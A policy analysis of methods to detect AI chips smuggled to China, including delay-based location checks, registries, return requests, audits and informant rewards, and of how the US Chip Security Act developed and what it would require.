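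### What it would cost

Avellar and Grunewald estimate that developing the firmware, the built-in software that controls the chip, would cost under $1 million. They estimate that landmarks would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. According to Transformer, the landmark estimate assumes 100 to 500 servers at roughly $25,000 a year each. For comparison, $12.5 million would buy only about 25 AI servers at $500,000 each.

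Avellar and Grunewald credit both figures to the 2024 IAPS paper, but that paper's estimates are lower. It estimates that several dozen landmarks would be enough to check that chips were outside restricted countries. Each landmark would cost $1,500 to $3,000 to set up and $2,000 to $6,500 a year to run. Fifty landmarks would therefore cost $375,000 to $1.1 million over three years, close to the paper's overall estimate of less than $1 million for several years. The paper describes its server costs as extremely tentative and does not itemise the firmware engineering.

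Nvidia or another operator could make the landmarks cheaper by renting space on existing cloud servers, as in the H100 demonstration. But some cloud companies send traffic through their own private networks, which can add delay. The unsigned design paper therefore recommends data centres with direct connections to the chip owners' internet providers. The cheapest server may be a poor choice near a border, where a fraction of a millisecond matters.

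None of these estimates appears to include the cost of investigating chips that fail the location check. Owners would also have to open their firewalls to the landmarks, and the chip companies would have to maintain the software for years. The whole system would probably still cost little compared with the hardware it covers, but the investigations could easily cost more than the landmarks.

Estimates of how long the method would take to develop also differ. Avellar and Grunewald list it among the methods that could be ready within about a year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates it as highly feasible but estimates two to four years. A firmware update for chips that already have a suitable key should take less time than a system that needs new hardware.

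### Satellite positioning and internet addresses

Satellite positioning and internet-address lookup are more familiar ways of finding a device. Both can be more precise than timing replies, but both are easier to deceive. IAPS gives these ranges:

| Method | Typical precision | Main weakness for AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite positioning, such as GPS | About 3 to 100 metres | Signals often fail indoors, and the owner can supply false ones |
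| Internet addresses and nearby networks | About 50 to 500 metres in good conditions | Relies on records and connections that the owner can manipulate |
| Delay of signed replies | About 10 to 1,000 km | Needs nearby landmarks and a protected key |

A GPS receiver works out its own position from satellite signals and reports it. Civilian GPS signals are not encrypted, and fake ones can mislead the receiver. In 2013 researchers from the University of Texas used fake signals to steer an $80 million yacht off course without its instruments detecting the deception. A data centre's walls and metal racks also block the weak satellite signals, and AI chips have no GPS antenna.

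Looking up an internet address in a database takes seconds and requires nothing from the chip. But the address shows where traffic appears to enter the internet, which may be far from the chip. The lookup is useful for catching careless owners and for checking whether other evidence makes sense.

The design paper suggests that data centres near a border, where timing is not precise enough, could also install antennas for Galileo, the European satellite system, which offers signals that a receiver can authenticate. This could provide the missing precision, but it would require the owner's cooperation.

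### Chips that do not reply

Landmarks could not have detected the boards in the New Jersey warehouses, because a boxed chip cannot send a signal. The method could reveal a diversion only later, when the chips might already be in China and beyond the reach of American agents. BIS and the seller could still learn of the diversion before the same buyer received another shipment.

The Super Micro case shows how useful this might be. If the buyer had agreed to connect each server to a landmark in Thailand within 60 days of delivery, hundreds of the servers allegedly diverted in the spring of 2025 would have missed the deadline by August, four months before BIS's inspection. The replicas could not have signed a challenge. The buyer could have asked for more time by saying its data centre wasn't ready, but BIS or Super Micro would then have had a specific claim to investigate.

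A chip may fail to reply for innocent reasons. It may be a spare, be awaiting repair or be on a network that its owner keeps off the internet for security. A firewall may also block the challenge until the owner changes its settings. Missing replies can be detected only if someone keeps a record of which chips should reply. A few missing replies, such as three from a data centre of 3,000 chips, probably mean little, but a visit would be justified if 3,000 chips from one buyer did not reply.

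### False alarms

Chips that reply too slowly create a similar problem. If a million chips took the test each week and 1% of those in permitted locations failed because of network trouble, there would be about 10,000 false alarms a week, more than three times the number of end-use checks that BIS recorded in two years. BIS could not investigate these alarms one by one.

The design paper proposes repeating the test over hours or days and flagging a chip only if the suspicious readings continue. This works well against temporary congestion. If failures were independent, only one honest chip in a million would fail three times in a row. But chips in the same data centre share a connection, and a bad route can last for months, so thousands of honest chips could fail every test together.

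An operator could reduce this problem by measuring each site's normal delay when the chips are installed and setting up a closer landmark if the connection is too slow. It could also treat a failure across an entire data centre as one case. Avellar and Grunewald suggest using the delay test as a first screen and following up anomalies with video or on-site inspections. That would give BIS's few inspectors a better basis for choosing which sites to inspect.

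### Keys, landmarks and remote users

The test works only if no other device can use the chip's secret key. If someone extracted the key, another device could sign replies in the chip's place, and a fast reply would no longer show where the chip was. James Petrie, a specialist in chip security at the Future of Life Institute, told Mulligan that Nvidia's key is on the chip and difficult to remove. Extracting it would take highly specialised tools, though a buyer with enough money and a strong motive might try.

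Someone who controlled a landmark server could make it report false times, so operators need to protect the landmarks and compare their results. The design paper favours calculations that remain accurate when a minority of landmarks are faulty or compromised. Placing landmarks close to China improves precision, but IAPS warns that Chinese authorities could more easily interfere with servers inside China.

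Avellar and Grunewald rate the method as highly effective, meaning that even state-linked buyers would find it difficult to evade. IAPS thinks the check would probably deter companies that want to avoid discovery, but that a sophisticated and determined adversary could defeat it. IAPS's view seems better supported, since no one has published a test of the complete system against an owner trying to deceive it. The check could still catch smugglers who lack the skill or money to deceive it, and raise costs for the rest.

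Even a perfect measurement would show only where a chip is, not who is using it remotely. The Blackwell chips that Indosat bought to serve INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, could have replied promptly from Indonesia while INF Tech used them. To find out who is using a chip, investigators need the data centre's customer records.

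## Registries, outside auditors and other ways of keeping track

Landmark servers can detect a missing reply only if someone has listed which chips should respond. Avellar and Grunewald point out that BIS already requires inventory logs and twice-yearly reports from the data centres it has approved in advance as "Validated End Users". Other buyers have no such duty. Researchers have proposed several ways to close this gap without adding any new function to the chips.

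### A register of chips and owners

A registry would record each controlled chip's serial number, owner and location. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), a paper on monitoring large AI training runs, describes a version in which each company that handles a chip on its way to the customer is responsible for it until the next company takes over. The registry would then link the chip's number to its final owner, who would have to update the entry after reselling or damaging the chip. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes also recording the chip's location, and estimates that a registry could be ready in less than a year.

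The first entries should be fairly reliable because so few companies make advanced chips. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) argues that it would be very hard to build a factory for unregistered "ghost chips". BIS could then compare what each company reports selling with what the next reports receiving. If a distributor received 1,000 chips, sold 600 and still holds 300, it has to account for the other 100. If two companies report holding a chip with the same serial number, at least one entry is wrong.

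A registry could have helped BIS investigate Megaspeed. The agency could have listed the serial numbers of the roughly 50,000 imported chips that Nvidia had not catalogued at Megaspeed's sites, and asked the company to produce them.

But each entry after the first sale depends on the owner's honesty. If a Malaysian reseller sends servers to China and leaves its entry unchanged, the registry will still place them in Malaysia. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes making the latest recorded holder responsible for a diverted chip. An established distributor would then want to record each sale promptly, to pass on the responsibility. A shell company at the end of the chain would have no such incentive, since it could close before anyone asked for the chips, though BIS would still learn at once from the registry who had supplied it.

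Chips sold before the registry opened are another problem, because the current owners of millions of them would have to come forward. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) warns that developers are getting better at combining different kinds of hardware, so they could add older, unregistered chips to a training run without the regulator's knowledge.

### A duty to report resales

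Grunewald and Fist propose a simpler system that BIS could introduce under its existing powers and budget. Companies would notify BIS of large sales and moves, and BIS would build its database from these reports instead of registering every chip. Their draft rule is modelled on an existing one for thermal imaging cameras. It covers changes of owner or location that involve a foreign party or place and more than 100 items in three months. The previous owner would have to report each item's serial number, the new owner, the new address and the dates of the transfer.

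The report is due by the end of the month after the transfer. A reseller that shipped servers on 1 March would have until 30 April to report it, by which time the servers could be running in China. Reporting would help BIS reconstruct a shipment's route but would rarely stop the shipment.

The threshold is also high. If each server counts as one item, a company could move 99 eight-chip servers every three months, or almost 3,200 chips a year, without telling BIS. The order for 27 servers in the case against Greg Lui would have been well below the threshold. The draft covers only goods classified under 4A090, which include H100 baseboards but not A100 modules or Super Micro servers with A100 baseboards. BIS could easily add the missing categories. Lowering the threshold would mean more paperwork for small distributors, which would probably report by hand.

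Foreign resellers would have some reason to cooperate. Failing to report would violate the Export Administration Regulations, and BIS could fine the reseller, put it on the Entity List and advise Nvidia to stop supplying it. BIS would also have an easier case, because it would only need to prove that the reseller had not reported a transfer, not that the chips had reached China. These penalties would matter to a reseller whose business depends on Nvidia products, but they would do little to deter a company set up for a single deal.

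### Asking for the chips back

BIS could test whether the records are true by asking owners to send in randomly chosen chips. Avellar and Grunewald develop this idea from CNAS's *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023). BIS would draw serial numbers from a registry, and the owner would have 24 to 48 hours to ship those chips to a nearby US embassy, consulate or commercial office. Staff would check the chips and send them back. If a chip arrived late, showed signs of tampering or never came, BIS would investigate or visit the site.

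Suppose a buyer has secretly sold 10% of its chips and BIS asks to see 30, chosen at random. Each chosen chip has a 90% chance of still being there. The chance that all 30 are there is 0.9³⁰, or about 4%, so BIS will find at least one chip missing about 96% of the time. The table applies the same calculation to other shares sold. The size of the fleet makes little difference, provided it is much larger than the sample.

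| Share of chips missing | Chance that a request for 30 finds a gap | Chips needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 26% | 299 |
| 5% | 79% | 59 |
| 10% | 96% | 29 |
| 25% | Over 99.9% | 11 |

The method is therefore good at catching buyers who resell much of their stock but often misses those who resell a little. A company that diverted 1,000 of its 100,000 chips, or 1%, would still pass a request to show 30 randomly chosen chips about three times in four.

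Random checks can also cover the whole market. ChinaTalk's *how to enforce the chip ban* estimates that 5,000 inspections a year would give BIS more than 90% confidence that nobody was smuggling enough chips for a supercomputer. For example, if about 2,300 of 5 million chips in use were missing, 5,000 inspections of one chip each would have a 90% chance of finding at least one missing chip. BIS now carries out about 1,500 end-use checks a year for all the goods it controls.

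#### Disruption and substitution

Avellar and Grunewald expect return requests to cause little disruption because data centres already replace faulty chips. They cite a study of 1,056 A100 and H100 chips at the US National Center for Supercomputing Applications, in which about 0.45% of the chips needed physical replacement each year. They conclude that return requests would add only a small fraction to this work.

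That is true only for large fleets. At the same rate, an owner of 100,000 chips would replace about 450 a year, so a request for 30 would add 7%. An owner of 1,000 would replace four or five, so the same request would add nearly seven times the usual number. Removing one module may also mean shutting down a server with seven others. BIS could lend replacement chips, as Avellar and Grunewald suggest, or ask for five chips a month for six months, which gives the same 96% chance.

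The replacement rate also helps BIS judge owners' claims that chips have failed. An owner of 1,000 chips can plausibly say that a few failed in a year, but not that 100 did.

A dishonest owner might try to bring the requested chips back in time. A flight from Shenzhen to Kuala Lumpur takes about four hours, so meeting the deadline does not by itself prove that a chip was in Malaysia. But an owner who had sold 10% of its chips would typically have to recover three of the 30 chips from customers who were using them. Avellar and Grunewald would also require owners to use an established courier, which would make it harder to ship from an unauthorised place.

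Sending a different chip with a forged label would be easier. If the embassy checked only labels, an owner that had sold 900 chips and kept 100 could repeatedly relabel the 100 to stand in for the 900. Staff could prevent this by switching on each chip and checking its cryptographic key, where the model supports it. They would need suitable servers, training and secure storage. Avellar and Grunewald would therefore start with a few high-risk places, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia.

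### Inspections by video

An inspector can also check a data centre by live video, without travelling or removing any chips. Avellar and Grunewald describe two versions. In one, fixed cameras show the server room. In the other, a staff member walks through the building with a camera while the inspector gives directions, such as to open a particular rack or read out a serial number.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) already uses fixed cameras in tamper-indicating containers to watch nuclear material. For AI chips, the main worry is that the owner could replace the live picture with an AI-generated one. Inspectors can make this harder by asking staff to do something unexpected, such as hold up a code they have just received. Each camera can also carry an identifying cryptographic key and be placed in view of another camera so that tampering is visible. The IAEA's cameras are not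 sold commercially. Avellar and Grunewald found an off-the-shelf model that seems suitable, but could not confirm that it records its location.

Video can mislead an inspector even when it is genuine. In the Super Micro case, an inspector watching by video would have found it harder than one on site to discover that the replicas did not work. Cameras also show only the places the owner has declared. Avellar and Grunewald note that the IAEA's early inspections, which concentrated on declared facilities, missed Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme. They rate both kinds of video inspection as moderately effective and would use them alongside other checks.

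### Following the paperwork

Documentation tracing uses documents to follow a random sample of chips from the manufacturer to the data centre. The person doing the check compares the licence, purchase order and invoice with shipping records, such as the air waybill, the courier's tracking data and the receiving warehouse's log. Avellar and Grunewald think AI language models could do much of the reading.

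Some of these documents are much better evidence than others. NYU's *Trust, But Verify…Therein Lies the Rub* (2024) points out that an end-use certificate is only the buyer's own account, and a smuggler will not use it to admit to smuggling. A courier's tracking record comes from a company that usually has no stake in the deception. With access to the courier's records in Operation Gatekeeper, Lenovo could have seen that Alan Hao Hsu's first baseboards were going to Hong Kong and not to the American customer he had described.

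Foreign companies' records are hard for US officials to obtain, so Avellar and Grunewald see tracing mainly as a way to confirm that American companies and their foreign subsidiaries are not selling directly to prohibited customers.

### Auditors paid by the importer

BIS does not have enough staff to do all these checks itself. Grunewald's *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement* proposes that importers of certain goods hire private auditors accredited by BIS. Accounting firms, inspection companies and even manufacturers could apply. BIS would approve each auditor's plan, and the auditor would visit data centres at random, check that the number of servers looked right and examine a few closely. BIS could make an audit a condition of a licence, or exempt audited exports from needing one.

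Grunewald estimates that about 70 inspections a month per million chips, with more frequent visits to large sites, would give a 95% chance of detecting the diversion of a randomly chosen chip within six months. This would cost about $2.5 million a year, or roughly $3,000 per inspection. Grunewald puts the cost at 0.005% of the chips' price, which implies $50,000 per chip. At half that price, the share would still be only 0.01%. The 95% figure is less certain because it depends on auditors recognising diversion when they visit, and the Super Micro replicas show that they may not.

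The importer would pay for the audits, which saves public money but creates a conflict of interest, because an auditor that finds violations may lose the customer. The allegedly "friendly" auditor in the Super Micro case illustrates this risk.

Two examples from other industries suggest ways to limit the conflict. The Australian Department of Agriculture lets private auditors check food exporters but bars anyone the exporter employs directly (*Approved auditor information*). For meat going to the United States, only the department's own auditors may inspect the establishments. Palmarozzo (2023), in *Essays on Audit Program Design, Audit Quality, and Violation Resolution*, studied audits of a global clothing brand's suppliers and found that the brand's in-house auditors did better audits and recorded more violations than auditors it engaged in other ways. But those auditors worked for the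 brand, which wanted to know about problems at its suppliers, whereas an AI chip importer's auditor would work for the company under inspection.

BIS could get closer to the clothing brand's arrangement by choosing the auditor itself and collecting the fee from the importer. It could also rotate auditors and reinspect some sites to check whether the first auditor missed anything. These measures would need more BIS staff than letting importers choose their own auditors. Grunewald estimates, with high uncertainty, that the equivalent of 6 to 14 full-time employees could run the basic programme.

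The owner would remain liable for diverting the chips. Under Grunewald's proposal, BIS could penalise an auditor for not carrying out its approved plan, for example by skipping visits. An auditor that made every visit but overlooked the replicas might escape a penalty. BIS could also punish careless inspections, but auditors would then charge more or turn down risky customers, who most need an audit.

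### Rewards for informants

Some of the best information about smuggling has come from people in the supply chain, such as the representative of the warehouse company in Operation Gatekeeper. The version of the Stop Stealing our Chips Act that the Senate passed in May 2026 (reproduced in Congress.wiki, 2026) would pay informants 10% to 30% of what the government collects in fines that result from their original information. Foreigners would qualify, and informants could report anonymously through a lawyer, though BIS might require their names before paying. BIS would have 60 days to decide whether a report was credible and, if it was, open an investigation.

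Fines would pay for the rewards and part of the cost of investigating reports. The model is a programme at the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets. Grunewald and Fist report that that programme has awarded more than $2.2 billion to 444 people, an average of about $5 million each. According to IAPS's *Issue Brief*, the BIS programme is likely to pay for itself too.

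The rewards would be least attractive in cases involving shell companies. An informant could have earned at least $25 million from Applied Materials' $252 million settlement, but if BIS could collect only $1 million from a shell, the reward would be $100,000 to $300,000. The bill mentions forfeited property in describing the programme's purpose, but its award rules mention only fines, so someone who led BIS to a warehouse full of smuggled chips might get nothing if the owner couldn't pay a fine. Congress could fix this by also basing awards on the value of seized goods.

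The bill also generally excludes information that people obtain through compliance or internal audit work. Those people can still qualify in some cases, such as when they report the problem internally and wait 120 days. If the law had existed and Super Micro's compliance staff had reported their concerns internally in October 2024, when they first paused shipments, the wait would have ended by February 2025, before the alleged diversions of that spring.

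Some rewards for informants already exist. National Law Review's *Reporting Technology Import/Export Violations* describes a Justice Department pilot programme and the False Claims Act, which lets people sue on the government's behalf over matters such as tariff evasion and contract fraud. Grunewald and Fist want Congress to allow similar lawsuits over export violations. An informant could then pursue a case even if the Justice Department declined to take it over, which would matter if senior officials were holding up an investigation.

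The Senate passed the informant bill unanimously, according to the Office of Senator Mark Warner's *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (2026). A House committee had approved its own version by 43 votes to 1 on 22 April, and FastDemocracy's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* (2025) lists no House action since. In early December, congressional leaders agreed to attach three other chip bills, but not this one, to the annual defence package, according to The Business Times' *US Congress moves closer to adopting tougher China AI chip curbs*.

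### Comparing the methods

The costs and burdens in this table are rough judgements, apart from Grunewald's staffing estimate for auditors.

| Method | Stage covered | Cost to government | Burden on buyers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registry | From manufacture to disposal | Moderate: a database and staff to test the entries | Low: an update after each sale or move | A dishonest owner can leave the entry unchanged |
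| Duty to report resales | Large sales and moves | Low: a database | Low | Smugglers can split shipments or stay silent |
| Return requests | After delivery, including storage | Moderate: storage and trained staff at US posts | Moderate, and higher for small fleets | The owner can relabel other chips |
| Video inspections | After delivery, mainly in data centres | Low to moderate | Moderate: cameras or staff time | Replicas and false video |
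| Documentation tracing | From sale to delivery | Low if software reads the papers | Low | Forged papers and foreign companies' closed records |
| Accredited auditors | After delivery | 6 to 14 BIS staff | A small fee and access to the site | The importer pays the auditor |
| Informant rewards | Any stage | Fines pay the rewards, but investigators need time | None directly | Small rewards when the smuggler cannot pay |

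### Sending inspectors last

Together, these methods could save BIS's inspectors many trips. Suppose 100 buyers in Malaysia each bought 1,000 AI chips, and five of them secretly sold 10% of their chips to China. BIS first compares the registry with sellers' reports and the results of the delay-based location check. Suppose this flags 20 buyers, including four of the five smugglers.

BIS then asks each of the 20 for 30 chips, or 600 in total, which is about 12 a week if the requests are spread over a year. Each smuggler has a 96% chance of failing, so BIS will probably catch all four. Perhaps two honest buyers also fail, one because a courier was late and the other because a chip was broken. The courier's records can clear the first, and a video call showing the broken chip can clear the second. Inspectors then have four sites to visit instead of 100.

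The fifth smuggler passed the first check, so BIS never asked it for any chips. BIS could also send the request each year to ten buyers picked at random from the 80 that raised no suspicion. The smuggler would have a one-in-eight chance of receiving a request in any given year, and BIS might well hear about it from an informant first.

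## The Chip Security Act and the dispute over mandatory tracking

A dishonest owner has no reason to register its chips, respond to a landmark server or let in an auditor unless a rule requires it. The Chip Security Act would require the Commerce Department to write such a rule for AI chips sent abroad. In early December 2026, congressional leaders agreed to include the bill in the annual defence package. As of 4 December, they had not published the final text, and neither chamber had voted on it.

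The latest public version of the bill is the US House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which the bill's sponsor, Representative Bill Huizenga, offered on 28 June. People familiar with the negotiations told Eastland, a Bloomberg reporter, that the bill had changed little. The June text is therefore probably a good guide to the final one, though earlier drafts show that a single word can make a large difference.

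### What would count as tracking

The June text covers chips and servers under export-control entries 3A090, 4A090 and 5A002.z, and close equivalents, if their makers design or market them for data centres. It excludes conventional processors, network switches and gaming cards, the last because they are not designed or marketed for data centres. The rule would apply when someone exports, reexports or transfers a chip within a foreign country. A server already running in Malaysia would apparently not be covered until its owner sold or moved it.

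Each chip would need a "chip security mechanism". Despite the name, this need not be anything in the chip. The text lists four kinds:

- periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's approved site;
- periodic statements that all the chips are accounted for, from a company with a US headquarters, its subsidiary or another entity that Commerce considers reliable;
- location checks through a landmark server;
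- any other method, or combination of methods, that Commerce finds can show "with significant confidence" that a chip has not gone illegally to a country of concern.

One of these would be enough, and Commerce could set different requirements for different regions and companies. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who supports the bill, says any chip leaving the country "should be tagged so we can tell what country it goes to". The bill's text requires less than that. If an auditor visits a buyer's site twice a year, the buyer might never have to connect its chips to anything.

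Company statements suit American cloud providers that run their own data centres abroad. The text accepts them only from companies that keep continuous, secure control of the chips' operation, repair and disposal. But it refers to a company's headquarters, not its ownership, so RiCloud AI, the Californian company with a Chinese parent, could ask to vouch for servers it operated abroad. Commerce would then have to decide whether to trust it.

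Countries of concern are those under a US arms embargo, including China, and any others that Commerce adds. The mechanism would have to reveal only whether a chip has gone to one of them illegally, not whether a Chinese company is using it remotely or the owner has resold it within Malaysia.

The bill also does not direct Commerce to apply the rule to chips inside the United States. This matters for schemes like the one in Operation Gatekeeper, in which Alan Hao Hsu's group bought chips from American suppliers and hid the exports. A smuggler who declares chips as "adapters" would skip the audit or location check that an honest exporter would arrange before shipping. The law would help in such a case only if Nvidia put the same location software on every chip it sold, in the United States and abroad, and someone noticed which chips never responded.

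### How the bill changed

The first version, the US House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* of May 2025, was much stricter about location. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the main passages of the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in March 2026. The table compares both versions with the June text.

| | May 2025 | March 2026 | June 2026 |
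|---|---|---|---|
| What exported chips need | Location verification | A mechanism that can reliably verify whether a chip has gone illegally to a country of concern, "to the maximum extent practicable" | The same, but only as far as it is consistent with Commerce's own recommendations |
| Deadline for the requirement | 180 days | One year | One year |
| What a company must report to BIS | Credible information about diversion or tampering | Any failure of the mechanism to confirm that a chip has not been diverted | The same, if Commerce decides to require reports |
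| Improved mechanisms later | Commerce must require those it finds appropriate | Commerce may require them | Commerce may require them |
| Latest date for improved mechanisms | About three years after enactment | About four years | About four years |

The deadlines had lengthened well before the committee vote. In July 2025, a marked-up draft from the US House of Representatives moved the reporting deadline from 180 days to one year. An August 2025 version (US House of Representatives, 2025) also gave Commerce a year to require location verification, which remained mandatory.

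By March 2026, location verification had become one option among several. The reporting requirement also narrowed. The first version required licence holders to report chips they learned were in the wrong place or with the wrong user, even if the chips were still in a friendly country. The later versions cover only diversion to countries of concern, so they would not require a report if a reseller in Kuala Lumpur handed licensed servers to an unapproved company in Johor.

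In return, the committee's March text would require a report when a chip missed its location check, once the company had had reasonable time to verify or repair the mechanism. Under the first version, a seller that heard nothing about its chips had nothing to report, which rewarded sellers for not asking. This change matters more than the lost six months for catching a buyer like the one in the Super Micro case. The June text put it at risk by replacing "includes a reporting requirement" with "may include".

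The first version of the bill let Commerce demand records only from holders of licences or other export authorisations. The June text extends this to anyone involved in designing, making, selling, guarding or distributing exported chips, so BIS could demand records from a warehouse company or a reseller that had never applied for a licence. The June text also names 5A002.z, part of the entry under which BIS classifies Super Micro servers with A100 baseboards. The first version covered such servers only if they counted as "substantially similar" to the goods it listed.

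### From committee to the defence package

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the bill in the Senate in May 2025, and Huizenga led the House version with members of both parties. Two months later, the White House's AI Action Plan called on the government to explore location verification for AI chips, as Transformer reported. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the House version by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*. The committee's chairman, Brian Mast, argued in its *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026) that a country exporting AI chips needs confidence that they won't end up with the Chinese military.

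Security groups had lobbied for the vote. FDD Action's *H.R. 3447 / S. 1705, Chip Security Act* (2026), published the day before the vote, endorsed the bill as a way to make export controls more effective and make it harder for China to get American chips.

*Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a news story republished by the Office of Senator Banks, reported on 15 July that the Senate's defence bill would include the Chip Security Act and two other chip bills. But the Senate did not debate the defence bill that month. On 23 July, its leaders withdrew the motion to take up the bill, according to the legislation tracker BillTrack50 (2026).

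During negotiations between the two chambers, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval that the chip bills needed. He did so on 3 December, shortly before Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified to his committee. A year earlier, Nvidia had led a successful campaign, with White House support, to remove another chip bill from the defence package. This year's measures stayed in the package through the stage at which administrations usually lobby for final changes. Congress has passed a defence package every year for half a century, so this one is likely to become law.

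### Is tracking feasible?

Nvidia and other companies in an industry group argued that tracking chips was untested and possibly infeasible. This was a serious objection to the first version of the Chip Security Act, which gave companies 180 days to provide location verification for every exported chip. Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill and a physicist who had designed chips, replied in 2025 that much of the technology was already built into Nvidia's products.

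Nvidia has since weakened its own side's argument. On 30 November 2026, it announced that "neoclouds" (companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States would have to use its previously optional Fleet Intelligence software to help combat smuggling (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* adds that Nvidia will use the software to verify the identity and location of chips during BIS inspections, and will visit customers' sites after delivery.

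Nvidia can hardly maintain that tracking is infeasible while requiring its customers to do it. Even so, its announcement does not show that tracking works on the scale the law would need. Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 chips, but millions are in service, and it cannot confirm the identity of older models such as the H100. Nvidia has not disclosed how it will penalise customers who refuse, or how often the reported location is wrong. The requirement may also not cover resellers that aren't neoclouds.

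The June text largely avoids the problem. It requires techniques that are feasible on the day the law takes effect and rules out any requirement to change the hardware. If location software does not work on the H100, BIS can accept audits for H100s. This makes the law easier to carry out but also gives companies a reason to keep arguing that software checks are not ready, since the alternative may be an audit scheduled weeks in advance.

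Some supporters of mandatory tracking have a financial interest in it. ASF and GeoComply's *Leveraging Existing Location Verification Technology to Adapt Export Controls* argues that smugglers rely on exporters being unable to compare a chip's declared destination with its actual location. The court cases support that claim. But GeoComply sells location checks and could win customers if the government made them compulsory, so its confidence in the technology deserves the same caution as Nvidia's earlier doubts.

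### Would it make chips less secure?

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* compares the bill to the Clipper chip, an encryption device that the US government promoted in the 1990s. Clipper scrambled telephone calls but gave the authorities a way to unscramble them. Officials insisted it was secure until a researcher at AT&T found a major design flaw in 1994, and only one commercial phone ever used it.

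The comparison with Clipper is only partly apt. Clipper gave the government access to what people said, whereas a location check needs only a signed reply and its timing. The flaw that the researcher, Matt Blaze, published also let users keep the encryption while blocking the government's access, so it illustrates the risk of owners cheating a mandatory check more than the risk of hackers exploiting one.

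Tracking software still carries some risk. Any program that accepts outside messages gives attackers something to probe, and an error in the software could affect thousands of customers at once. Site audits avoid these risks, but an auditor who collects serial numbers and floor plans creates another confidential record to protect.

Huizenga's amendment responds to the objection with a list of limits. Under these, the Act does not direct Commerce to require a kill switch, a "geofencing" function that stops a chip working outside a permitted area, or anything that would meaningfully undermine cybersecurity. The first version had directed Commerce to study ways of changing how illicitly acquired chips function, which could have led to a kill switch. However, the new wording doesn't ban these measures, and it leaves Commerce's other powers unchanged.

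The order of the studies is also a weakness. The text requires Commerce to analyse whether a method could introduce new vulnerabilities only in the later reviews of improved mechanisms, the first of which is due after two years. For the initial choice, Commerce must analyse costs and consult security experts, but it need not study vulnerabilities specifically. BIS could publish such a study anyway, which would give it a stronger answer to critics.

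### Sales and trust abroad

Foreign customers may also object to American equipment that reports its location to an American company or government. The Chinese government has been the most vocal. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in the H20, a less powerful chip made for the Chinese market, and cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. A year later, as the chip bills moved towards inclusion in the Senate's defence bill, Beijing denounced the curbs as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

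China has an interest in keeping smuggled chips untraceable, but its complaint also concerns lawful sales to China, because the requirement covers exports to any foreign country. A Chinese company with a licence for H200s might have to connect them to a landmark server or admit an auditor. Beijing already restricts H200 imports, and tracking would give it another reason to favour domestic chips.

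US authorities have already used a cruder form of tracking without a new law. They secretly placed tracking devices in selected shipments that they considered likely to be diverted to China, according to a Reuters story carried by The Nation Thailand as *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China* (2025). Unlike a location check, these devices can follow a boxed chip. But they are practical only for shipments that investigators already suspect, and a smuggler who finds one can throw it away. Customers might find a published rule with known limits easier to accept than a hidden device.

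Tracking could also increase sales. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress told Semiconductor Engineering that the United States could ship more chips to "semi-trusted" countries if it could check that they stayed there. Buyers in Malaysia, for example, have needed licences since November 2026, and a reliable location record would help licensing officers check where the chips are, one of their main concerns. But under the June text, Commerce would only recommend to Congress whether chips with security mechanisms should face looser controls, so those buyers have no guarantee of easier access. Countries that accept tracking would take on its burdens before knowing whether they would benefit.

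The text would let Commerce waive any requirement if it found, after consulting the Departments of State, Defense and Energy, that the mechanisms placed an undue burden on American competitiveness and were inconsistent with national security. Commerce would also have to find that its existing powers had not dealt adequately with competing foreign chips, and give Congress 30 days' notice and a quantitative justification. These conditions are demanding, but the other departments could not veto a waiver, and some members of Congress may want to add a veto after the dispute over Megaspeed.

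### Too slow and too predictable?

Rehman argues that the bill is too lenient because its deadlines are too long and its audits too easy to prepare for. Rehman claims no legal expertise and did not research the bill deeply, but both points follow from its wording. If the president signed the package in late December 2026, Commerce's recommendations to Congress would be due in late July 2027, a proposed rule in late September and a final rule in late December. Improved mechanisms might not become compulsory until the end of 2030.

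The first year of the schedule is easier to defend than the later ones. Avellar and Grunewald thought that location checks based on signal delay could be ready within about a year, and BIS would need some of that time to hear from companies and foreign governments. A rule finished in 180 days might have accepted whatever Nvidia offered. The four-year wait for improvements is harder to justify, because smugglers can adapt to a published rule much faster. Commerce can act sooner, since all of these dates are upper limits.

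Rehman objects to the word "periodic" in the audit requirement because it does not require random timing or short notice. Announced visits already failed in the Super Micro case, which involved replica servers. But the word also allows surprise audits. BIS could require two audits a year, on dates the auditor picks at random and with a day's notice, if buyers and host governments agreed. Unless the final rule specifies timing and notice, a company could satisfy the law with announced visits.

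### What BIS would have to do

BIS, whose licensing unit is already short of experienced staff, would have a lot of writing to do before the Act produced any alerts. The bureau would have to begin its assessment on the day of enactment, report within 210 days, and propose a rule based on the report 60 days later. It would then have about three months to consider comments and issue the final rule. After that, it would have to conduct four further reviews, the first within two years and the others annually, and assess foreign chips every year.

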